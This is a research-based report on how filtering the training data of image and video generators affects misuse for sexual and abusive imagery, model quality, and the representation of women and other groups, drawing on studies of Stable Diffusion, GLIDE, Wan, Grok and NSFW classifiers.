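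Raters judged the mothers generated after filtering to be 12.5 years older with CC3M and 8.8 years older with LAION-Face. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and the babies disappeared after filtering. Young mothers are more likely to be photographed with small children, so a filter that removes images of children also removes images of young mothers. The LAION-Face model also became more likely to draw "mother" and "woman" as paintings or other stylised images.

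The team then tried filters with fewer false positives, to test whether wrongly deleted data had caused these changes. On LAION-Face, this removed the significant change in mothers' ages and the extra stylisation of women. But on CC3M, the new filter made the model significantly worse at drawing playgrounds, which the original filter had not done, and made images of mothers more stylised.

Oddly, the filter that deletes fewer harmless pictures did more damage to the model's images of playgrounds. Chance may have played a part, because Crețu and colleagues report only one training run for each dataset with the main filter, and Friedrich and colleagues' repeated runs show how much filtered models can differ from one another. The changes that appeared with both filters, such as the older mothers in images from models trained on CC3M, are more convincing than those that appeared with only one.

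Most of this would not have shown up in an overall image-quality score similar to FID. That score changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, both for CC3M.

### Removing everyone

OpenAI removed people from the training data of its small public GLIDE model, which avoided the difficulty of telling children from adults. This also removed both parts of the combination, since a model that can't draw people can't draw children or naked adults.

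People are easier to detect than children because the classifier doesn't have to estimate age, but an early version still missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden. *GLIDE* reports that using a version of CLIP that processes images in finer detail fixed the cases OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI then ran the classifier on 1,024 more images, looked through those it had labeled as free of people, and found no people in them.

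A clean sample of that size can't prove that the whole dataset was clean. The filter could still have missed two or three pictures in every thousand, or a few hundred thousand in a dataset of a hundred million. Yet testers never got a recognisable person out of the model. Perhaps the filter missed far fewer pictures than that, or perhaps the few people left were too small or obscure for the model to learn much from. By contrast, Crețu and colleagues' filtered datasets still contained some children along with millions of adults, from whom a model can learn nearly everything about how a person looks.

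The comparison is not entirely fair, since GLIDE's public model had only 300 million parameters and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts its testers made. A larger model might have learned more from the same filtered data. The public model could also edit pictures that users supplied, and *GLIDE* calls the potential misuse of that ability an important subject for further research.

Besides losing the ability to draw people, the filtered model became worse at combining things in general. The unfiltered model that OpenAI trained for comparison was much better at unusual requests, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered model also drew harmless symbols, including the recycling symbol, less accurately, which OpenAI attributes to its smaller dataset. Removing pictures of people also removed the many combinations of objects, places and actions they contain.

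## Have filtered models been misused less after release?

Filtered models have probably been misused less after release, but by much less than the headline numbers suggest. Of three generations of Stable Diffusion, the one with an announced filter for adult content has about 200 times fewer sexual versions than its predecessor. It also has about 80 times fewer versions of every other kind, which suggests that few people worked with it.

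The comparison comes from *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI tools came to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Searching for NCII raises legal and ethical problems, so the team counted sexual content in general and assumed that people use the same models for both. The assumption is plausible, but the counts below also include a lot of lawful material.

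### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion 1.x models on weakly filtered LAION data and released them between August and October 2022. In November 2022 it released 2.0 and announced that it had "further filtered" the data "to remove adult content using LAION's NSFW filter". Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023. Its technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data.

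Users fine-tune these models and upload the new versions for others to download. Kamachee and colleagues counted the uploads on one large model-sharing site, which tags sexual versions. They report the number of sexual versions and the ratio of sexual to ordinary ones, which together give the number of ordinary versions.

| Generation | Filter for adult content | Sexual versions | Ordinary versions (calculated) | Ratio |
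|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Weak | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | LAION's NSFW score | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |
| XL | Undisclosed | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual versions depends on how many people worked with a model as well as on what they wanted from it. Dividing by the number of ordinary versions removes most of the effect of popularity. If 2.x had the same ratio of sexual to ordinary versions as 1.x, it would have about 460 sexual versions. It has 186, about 60% fewer than expected from its popularity alone. With more than a thousand uploads, that difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than a 200-fold drop.

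The ratio probably understates the filter's effect, though, because the filter may have caused some of the unpopularity. Forum users complained that 2.0 was poor at sexual content, and one wrote that people had abandoned it for that reason. Anyone who did would also have stopped using it for landscapes and portraits, which lowers the count of ordinary versions too. But users also complained that 2.0 was bad at celebrities and at imitating artists, so the filter for adult content can't explain all of the unpopularity.

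The gap is even larger for finished pictures. Three searches for sexual images on the same site returned a total of 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for XL. The site stops counting at 100,000 per search, so the true gap is larger. These are raw totals, and one picture can appear in several searches. But the number of sexual pictures fell about 1,400-fold from 1.x to 2.x, far more than the number of ordinary versions did. That is hard to explain by popularity alone, unless people also made far fewer pictures with each version.

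### What else could explain the gap

Brack and colleagues' tests suggested that the new text encoder in 2.x could matter a great deal. A model that responds badly to the words in a sexual prompt is a poor starting point for making a sexual version, regardless of which images it was trained on.

Users may also have stayed with 1.x out of habit. By November 2022, they had already built up tools, settings and modified versions of it, so anyone who wanted sexual pictures had little reason to start again with 2.x, even if it had been equally capable. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the models' design and users' preferences may have contributed.

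The 2.x row also combines versions 2.0 and 2.1, although Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for 2.0. The published figures don't separate the two versions, so they can't show whether the stricter filter discouraged more sexual use.

XL is the weakest part of the comparison. Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual content, but their main evidence is that people use XL for sexual content. This is circular, because the presence or absence of a filter is supposed to explain that use. In Wu and colleagues' tests, XL as released produced a slightly smaller share of unsafe pictures than 2.1. XL may have had a decent filter and been fine-tuned anyway for its better image quality, or its training data may have been full of nudity that Wu and colleagues' prompts didn't bring out. Nobody outside the company can tell which without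 an account of the data.

According to CyberScoop, a class action now in court in the United States accuses Stability AI of releasing its first model despite knowing that its training data contained CSAM, and of later rolling back the stronger protections of version 2.0. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* describes the user backlash against that version, including a complaint about "censorship". Its account of how the models were later used relies on the comparison above, so it adds no independent evidence that Stability AI dropped the filter.

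### Video: a filter on paper and a lead in sexual content

For video generators, Kamachee and colleagues compared ten open-weight models that each had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 2025. They searched online forums and model-sharing sites for each model's name, and recorded its share of the ordinary results and of the sexual results. A ratio above 1 means that a model is more prominent in sexual content than in ordinary content. (This is a different ratio from the one for Stable Diffusion, which compares numbers of versions of a single model.)

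Alibaba's Wan models led the sexual results on model-sharing sites and came second on the forums. The table gives the figures for Wan.

| What the searches counted | Share of ordinary results | Share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum results | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Models on sharing sites | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Finished videos on one site | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Wan is somewhat overrepresented among the sexual videos, with about 16 Wan videos for every video from another model, compared with about 10 among the ordinary videos. The ratio in the last row barely shows this difference because a model with 90.6% of the ordinary videos can't have a ratio above 1.10. Still, Wan's share of the sexual videos is so large mostly because it is the site's favourite model for video of any kind.

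The forum figure is less reliable. A footnote in the same paper gives Wan's ratio on the forums as 1.39 instead of 2.54, with no explanation of the difference. Forum searches also count discussion, including complaints that a model is bad at something, and "Wan" is short enough to match unrelated text.

Alibaba states in its technical report for Wan 2.1 that it used computed NSFW scores to "systematically evaluate and filter inappropriate content" in all its training data. The report gives no threshold, error rate or share of data removed, and Alibaba didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

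The other developers disclosed even less. Kamachee and colleagues checked the English-language reports for all ten models and wrote to the developers. For eight of the models, they found no mention of filtering sexual material from the training data. Besides Alibaba, only the developers of CogVideoX mentioned it, in a brief email that didn't specify the method. The report for Cosmos, Nvidia's model, describes adversarial testing for sexual content and CSAM, but none of the reports describes testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. Five of the ten licences prohibit NCII, but a ban takes a developer no effort and is practically unenforceable once people can run the model at home.

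Whether a developer reported a filter isn't consistently related to how people used the model, either. Wan had a reported filter and a high ratio. CogVideoX also had a filter, but its ratio was below 1 on all three measures. The developer of Mochi 1 reported no filter, but the model's ratio was only 0.05 on both the forums and the sharing sites. Some developers may have filtered without reporting it, and users may avoid a model for sexual content because it draws people badly.

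### Was Wan's filter weak, or did users undo it?

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Wan's filtering "appears not to have been a strong safeguard". That is a fair description of the outcome, but it doesn't mean the filter missed a lot of explicit footage.

A search for Wan would find many sexual videos whether Alibaba's filter worked well or badly, because the team counted a model and all its modified versions as one family. If the filter caught only 50% of explicit clips, the finished model would have learned from plenty of them, and users could get sexual videos from it immediately. If it caught 99.9%, the original model might be nearly useless for this purpose, but a few users could fine-tune it on explicit clips and upload the results. Crețu and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed.

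Some versions of Wan can also start from a picture that the user supplies, and filtering the training data does not control what that picture contains.

A tester could separate these explanations by testing the unmodified model, then measuring how much fine-tuning it needs before it produces what the filter was meant to prevent. The fine-tuning result would have to be compared with that of a matching unfiltered model, which only Alibaba could easily provide. For now, Wan is good evidence that announcing a filter doesn't stop people from using a popular open-weight model for sexual content, but poor evidence about how well filters work.

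### Is a barrier worth having if people can get around it?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a barrier can do a lot of good even when determined people get past it, because many of those who make non-consensual intimate imagery are teenagers with little technical skill. Someone who acts on impulse may give up if the first attempt fails. A person who deliberately removes a safeguard is also easier to target legally. The paper is responding to a possible objection, which it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one developer's care is pointless when another releases a capable model without it. It cites no one who holds this view.

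They compare this with online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results led fewer people to look for them, even though the copies were still available. One review of the evidence found that removing the links raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

The piracy comparison supports removing search links better than it supports filtering training data. Removing links makes things harder for every user, while a filter makes things harder for whoever does the fine-tuning, and one person can do that for everybody else. If only one user in a hundred knows how to fine-tune a model, a filter stops the other 99 until that person uploads the result for them to download. Many teenagers don't handle models at all, but use ready-made services whose operators have the skills. The filter therefore makes fine-tuning harder for a fairly small number of capable people, and its effect on everyone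 else depends on whether those people can distribute their work.

Hosting sites are therefore important, and their record is mixed. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies and new regulation, a leading site banned models built to imitate real people. Users then organised to copy more than 5,000 of them to another host. Some broke that host's own rules but stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

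Kamachee and colleagues also argue that developers' early choices have lasting effects. People still use models trained on LAION's original dataset, although LAION has since withdrawn it. This is a good reason for the first developer to filter its data. It is a weaker reason for later developers, because it implies that users will stay with the unfiltered model they already have, as they seem to have done when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. The 2.x figures show that people used that model less for sexual content, but not that they made less of it overall, since many of those who wanted it probably kept using 1.x, which was still available.

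Still, an unfiltered rival cancels the gain from filtering only if it is about as good as the filtered model. Many users preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0, which came out only a month later. An image model from 2022 is a much poorer substitute for a current video generator. When few open-weight models can produce realistic video, each developer's decision about filtering matters more, and it matters most before a capable unfiltered model is available. For video, one may already be available. The Internet Watch Foundation, as quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, reported that it discovered roughly 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024 (a rise of 26,362%). More searching may explain part of this rise from a small base, but probably not most of it.

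It is still uncertain how much harder filtering makes misuse. Kamachee and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that it makes misuse substantially harder. *GLIDE* reports tests of OpenAI's filtered model with prompts, but not with fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering makes open-weight language models harder to tamper with. Casper and Biderman worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

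The language-model result may not carry over to image generators. A language model that has never read about a technical subject has to learn many separate facts to become useful in it. An image generator that already draws people, skin and poses may only need to learn how some of the missing parts look, and a modest set of pictures could be enough. Kamachee and colleagues write that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The most encouraging result they cite for image generators comes from suppressing sexual content after training, rather than from filtering the data. Models treated this way resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on such content, but most methods of this kind are much easier to undo.

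### Closed models, and what happened with Grok

Outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model on their own computers, so we would expect it to be misused less. DALL·E 2's record fits that expectation. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of real people on a large scale, although researchers did get it to produce some explicit pictures. But OpenAI had also blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked finished images, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. The training filter may have helped, but nobody can tell how much.

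xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly a closed model can go the other way. In November 2025, its video generator had a lower ratio on the forums (0.58) than the leading open-weight models, even though xAI deliberately allowed it to produce sexual content. Within weeks, users were editing photographs of real people into sexualised ones by the thousand every hour.

The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI had introduced the image model in July 2025, and it better preserved a person's face when a user edited a photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added a button for editing pictures on the social network X, including pictures posted by other people. The surge followed within days. The regulator's timeline lists no new image model in December, which suggests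 that easier access, rather than a change in what the model had learned, set off the surge.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports estimated 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The Commissioner took no position on the number.

Another group, AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, the share had fallen to nearly 10%. Three weeks is very little time to retrain a large image generator on different data, so new restrictions on use are a likelier explanation, perhaps along with fading interest.

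A strict training filter might have prevented Grok's most explicit images, but probably not the rest. Most filters for explicit content would keep ordinary photographs of people in swimwear, and a model can learn from them how to draw anyone that way. Many of Grok's images were abusive because they showed a real person who had not agreed to it, and sometimes a child. No classifier can detect that lack of consent in training pictures of other people.

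It is also unclear whether xAI filtered its training data at all. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, abuse victims allege in a class action that the company trained Grok's ability to undress people on real images of their abuse.

Regulators have focused on how the companies ran the service. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images in this way without valid consent. The companies had since added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked, so the Commissioner left the case unresolved. X and xAI disputed the findings and argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. The Commissioner cannot force the companies to comply (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*,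 2026).

In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, was still open and had not found a breach. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users specified that the subjects had not consented. Ofcom's account of the case does not include that finding.

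The European Commission's investigation had no outcome by early December 2026. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X on 23 November. The company replied that users had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had since tightened them. It describes the safeguards as refusing requests for explicit images of minors or real people, so they are output filters.

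## What does a filter remove besides its target?

In 2022, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on its full dataset and one on a version with graphic violence and sexual content filtered out. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent imagery when prompted for it, but it also sometimes produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of almost only men.

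To find out whether the filters had caused this, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters used only the images, so the captions were a separate check on what was missing. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent, and "man" 6% less.

OpenAI suggests two possible reasons why filtering removes more images of women than of men, and both may apply. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifier may also be biased, for instance by wrongly flagging more harmless images of women. A more accurate classifier would fix only the wrongful flagging.

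The word counts can't fully explain the CEO pictures. If 86% of the captions with "woman" and 94% of those with "man" survive, the filtered data has about 9% fewer women for each man. If women were 20% of the CEOs in the full dataset, the same relative loss would leave them at just under 19%. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of the women in business settings, or guidance exaggerated a small difference. The result may also be partly due to chance, because OpenAI compared only two models and doesn't report how many pictures it looked at.

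### Restoring the balance with weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count more in training. In its toy dataset of cats and dogs, the filter leaves two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Doubling the training error for every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, so dogs again count as much as cats.

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which groups the filter has thinned out. The method therefore has to find them by itself. Let u be how common a kind of image x is in the unfiltered data, and f how common it is in the filtered data. Ordinary training on the filtered data minimises the average of the error L(x), weighted by f(x). If each image also gets the weight u(x)/f(x), that average becomes

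Σ f(x) · [u(x)/f(x)] · L(x) = Σ u(x) · L(x)

This is the average error over the unfiltered data, although the model trains only on images that passed the filter.

Nobody can measure u and f directly for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI sampled images from both datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each one came from, with even odds at the start. The probability p that an image of kind x came from the unfiltered data is

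p = u / (u + f)

and therefore

p / (1 − p) = u / f

This is the weight the correction needs. An image with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the toy dataset, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so their p is 0.6 and their weight is 1.5. For cats, p is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original even split.

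The classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would learn the filter's own rule and give every surviving image the same weight, since the filter kept them all, so the weighting would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect broad categories that the filter had thinned out, but could not identify which individual pictures the filter would have deleted.

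OpenAI first fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples found earlier. OpenAI gives no figures for this change. It then recounted the caption words, counting each one by its image's weight. The frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values, and most of the other words it checked also moved closer to theirs. These counts describe the weighted data rather than the images the model generates.

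Weighting the remaining pictures restores the original proportions, unless the filter removed every picture of a certain kind. Weighting also aims only to match the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already drew more male CEOs than female ones.

### Loosening the filter instead

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, partly because they had removed so many pictures of women.

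In early tests with users, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. The early model also sometimes drew suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, for harmless prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI doesn't attribute either problem to the looser filters, and much else had changed since DALL·E 2. But a trade-off is plausible, since a filter that keeps more borderline pictures of women will also keep some sexualised ones.

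According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the adult-content filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company fine-tuned the model on less strictly filtered data and released it as version 2.1 a few weeks later.

Stability AI loosened its filter considerably, from removing images with a LAION NSFW score above 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to removing only those above 0.98 for 2.1. Version 2.0 did no better than 2.1 in Brack and colleagues' tests, but the comparison is a little unfair to strict filtering, because 2.1 started from 2.0 and most of its training was on the strictly filtered data.

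### Whose pictures do nudity classifiers wrongly flag?

A filter for sexual content could remove so many pictures of people because most of the images it wrongly flags show people. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on photographs that they treated as harmless. The first was the CLIP-based classifier that LAION released with LAION-5B. The second was the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares an image's embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts. The third was an older image network that the makers of another web dataset had used as a filter.

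The photographs came from CC3M, a web dataset, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Human annotators had labelled the people in them by apparent gender. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | CC3M, women | CC3M, men | COCO, women | COCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
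| Older image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier, with a cutoff of 0.7, wrongly flagged pictures of women in CC3M 28 times as often as pictures of men. Their sample had 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men, so filtering it this way would reduce the women's share from 36% to 32%. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Stability AI used a much lower cutoff for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which would have flagged even more harmless pictures if the company used this classifier.

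Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. To see what had triggered LAION's classifier, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed. In almost every flagged picture, the face affected the score most. In one picture, a woman stood beside a man who was showing much more skin, yet the score depended mainly on her face. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity.

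These tests support OpenAI's suspicion that classifiers themselves can be biased against pictures of women. They don't rule out its other explanation, because CC3M comes from the web and some of its pictures of women may be more suggestive than its pictures of men. That could be one reason the gap is smaller in COCO, though LAION's classifier still flagged pictures of women there about six times as often as pictures of men.

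The errors also varied with skin tone and age. LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of the CC3M pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those of people with darker skin. It wrongly flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged about 15 to 29, but only 1.2% of the pictures of children. Stable Diffusion's checker had its highest error rate, 9.1%, on pictures of children, and many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in nappies. It also wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

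Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many explicit images each classifier missed, partly because they didn't want to download and keep them. The older network may miss more explicit images, so its few false alarms are not a reason to prefer it.

Newer models differ in which gender they favour. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested vision-language models that explain their decisions in words, using the same labelled CC3M pictures. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women, and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently less biased. A developer therefore has to measure the errors of the particular filter it uses rather than correct for a standard bias.

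In 2023, an investigation by The Guardian and the Pulitzer Center found that commercial image classifiers rated photographs of women as racier than photographs of men. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women. OpenAI used a Microsoft tool to correct the labels for DALL·E 3's output filter, and any bias in a tool like that could carry over to classifiers that learn from its scores.

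### Filters for quality select people too

Most of the images that developers discard are rejected because the caption doesn't match the picture or the picture isn't attractive enough. These images score well below a nudity filter's threshold, but removing them also changes who remains in the data.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets. Its raw collection, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion pairs. A standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best, as scored by CLIP. Hong and colleagues applied this filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and measured which groups passed more often.

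In about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more people as male than as female before the selection and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. The selection removed especially high proportions of older women and of boys and young men, who were already relatively rare in the data. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification".

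Of the captions that mentioned "woman" or "women", 61% passed, twice the overall rate. This is probably because many web captions don't describe the picture at all, so a caption that mentions a person is more likely to match. A count based on captions can therefore show women's share of the data rising while a count based on faces shows it falling, and it would be risky to rely on only one. Captions with words for gay, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words.

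The filter also kept captions containing "technology" or "career" more often when they were about men than about women, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" more often when they were about women. A filter that only checks whether captions match their images can therefore strengthen stereotypes, if CLIP has learned to treat some combinations as better matches than others.

Pass rates varied widely by language and country. English captions passed most often, at 48%, followed by captions in other Western European languages. Data from websites with Western country domains usually passed more often than data from other sites. CLIP was trained on English captions, so its scores often don't reflect whether a caption in another language is accurate. But Hong and colleagues still found some gaps between countries, though smaller ones, when they looked only at English text.

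The researchers do not claim that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with good captions, for example, and face-recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Their result for race also doesn't follow the pattern of amplification, since pictures they classed as showing Black people passed most often and those classed as showing Asian people passed least often.

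This selection does not reliably remove sexual material. DataComp's creators had already filtered CommonPool for NSFW content, yet Hong and colleagues found that about 1% of a sample of 400,000 pairs came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW. Scaled to all of CommonPool, that is about 130 million pairs, of which about 33 million would also pass the CLIP selection.

But these are counts of websites, and an adult website also has logos and harmless pictures. Cloudflare's category also includes violence and extremism. When Hong and colleagues read the roughly 4,000 captions from these sites, they judged 211 to be sexually explicit, and 11 of those passed the CLIP selection. Scaled up to the whole collection, that would be several hundred thousand pairs. They read only English text from sites in this category and did not open the images, so the true amount of explicit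 material could be much higher.

Filters for attractiveness can have the opposite effect. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined LAION's aesthetics predictor, which scores how good each image looks. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images this predictor had selected. About 1.2 billion images in LAION-5B have English captions and a score of at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reach 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality.

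Captions that mention women were more likely to be in the top group, while those that mention men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The top group had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" and nine with "transgender". Taylor and colleagues also used the predictor to score about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None from the museum's departments of Egyptian, Islamic or African art reached 6.5. Realistic paintings and photographs by Western and Japanese artists scored highest. They attribute these patterns partly to the people whose ratings trained the predictor, who were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

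Developers usually apply several filters in a row, and their effects multiply, so checking each filter separately would not reveal the final mix. Suppose a nudity filter keeps 86% of the pictures of women and 94% of those of men, as the captions in OpenAI's data suggest. A CLIP filter then keeps 25% of the remaining pictures of women and 29% of those of men, roughly the rates that Hong and colleagues found for faces. About 21.5% of the original pictures of women and 27% of those of men are left, or about a fifth fewer women for each man than in the raw data. An aesthetic filter might then raise the share of women again, though probably with different kinds of pictures.

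### Does training on safe data alone make a worse model?

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality when they removed 1.2% of their data. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a much larger cut in *Pristine Models*, removing about 38% of CC12M, a dataset of roughly 12 million captioned web images, and the model became clearly worse at following harmless prompts.

Some researchers argue that an image is rarely unsafe in every respect. Deleting a photograph of a rifle on sand also removes information about light, shadows, materials and how objects rest on a surface. They propose instead to train on everything, but to store what the model learns about unwanted concepts in a part of the model that the developer can later remove.

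This works by splitting the captions. For the rifle picture, a language model writes one caption that only names the unwanted thing, "An assault rifle", and another that describes the rest, "A dark object resting on sand". Each caption goes to its own branch of the network's attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture. The two branches have separate parameters, and the network adds their results together:

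x ← x + Δx(shared) + Δx(unsafe)

Here x is the network's internal representation of the picture, and each Δx is the change that one branch makes to it. The shared branch never receives the word "rifle", so it is less likely to learn what a rifle looks like. It can still learn about dark objects and sand. After training, the developer discards the unsafe branch and uses the rest of the model.

In a small test with handwritten digits, Sundara Rajan and colleagues treated the digits 5 to 9 as unsafe and used thick strokes only in the training pictures of those digits. With the unsafe branch removed, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data, but it could not draw 5 to 9.

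For CC12M, the researchers restricted 11 categories, including guns, blades, children, copyrighted characters and famous paintings. They also included harmless categories such as dogs, jackets and jeans to test the method on arbitrary concepts. They compared three models. The restricted rate is the share of 2,695 prompts for restricted content that produced what the prompt requested. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well a model handles detailed prompts, and the researchers used only the prompts without restricted content.

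| Training | Restricted rate | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 29.06% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Safe data only | 0.11% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| All data, unsafe branch removed | 1.63% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

Training on safe data alone almost eliminated the restricted content but lowered the DPG-Bench score by 4.9 points. The detachable branch recovered about 60% of that loss and about 30% of the loss on PRISM-Bench. But the resulting model produced restricted content about 15 times as often as the one trained only on safe data, though still far less often than the unfiltered model.

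The new design has more parameters, which could have explained its better pictures. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested this by enlarging the safe-only model to almost the same size. Its scores hardly changed, so the advantage probably comes from the additional data.

This doesn't contradict Friedrich and colleagues' result, because the cut was about 30 times as large and covered very common things. Removing images of jackets and jeans also removes many ordinary pictures of people. Neither experiment measured the damage from a cut of about 5%, like the one for DALL·E 2.

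A filter's effect on a model depends on which pictures it removes, as well as how many. OpenAI deleted almost a quarter of its dataset because the images were near-duplicates of others, and people slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the smaller set. In Sundara Rajan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, keeping only 131 dog-related classes out of 1,000 worsened the FID score for pictures of those classes from 6.7 to 8.2. Keeping 150 random classes worsened it from 8.7 to 19.1, though the cut was about the same size. The dog classes have a lot in common, so pictures of one breed help the model draw another. A filter is likely to do the most harm when it removes pictures that nothing else in the dataset can replace, as happened with playgrounds and young mothers when Crețu and colleagues removed children.

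The detachable branch also has weaknesses. In the ImageNet tests, one version almost never drew an unwanted object when the prompt named it, but drew it 6.2% of the time when the prompt only described it. The method also needs a classifier to decide which training images contain unwanted things, and the shared branch learns directly from any image the classifier misses. Developers can't use the method for CSAM, since they would have to train on it. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested the model with adversarial prompts but not with fine-tuning, which is the greater danger for an open-weight model.

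They also didn't test nudity, which may be harder to separate than a rifle. A caption can replace a rifle with "an object" and still describe the scene, but a model has to learn what bodies look like to draw people at all. If the separation worked for nudity, false alarms would do less harm than they do with an ordinary filter, because the model could still learn from most of a wrongly flagged picture of a woman.

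## Why are social stereotypes harder to find and filter than explicit images?

A filter can detect nudity in a single picture. A stereotype is usually a pattern across many pictures, each of which may be harmless on its own, so there is often no particular picture to remove.

In the earlier example of pictures captioned "nurse", suppose 900 show women and 100 show men. To get an equal split by deletion, the developer would have to drop 800 pictures of women, or 80% of all the pictures. The developer could instead keep everything and count each picture of a man nine times, but repeatedly training on the same 100 pictures makes the model more likely to copy them.

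Fixing one imbalance can also worsen another. Removing 800 pictures of women makes women rarer in the whole dataset, and LAION-400M already has fewer women than men.

The task grows with every group and role. Dividing the nurses by two genders, seven ethnic groups and nine age bands gives 126 combinations, with about eight pictures each on average. Some combinations probably have no pictures, and weighting can't fix that. The developer would have to repeat this for doctors, cleaners and every other job, and for activities and places too.

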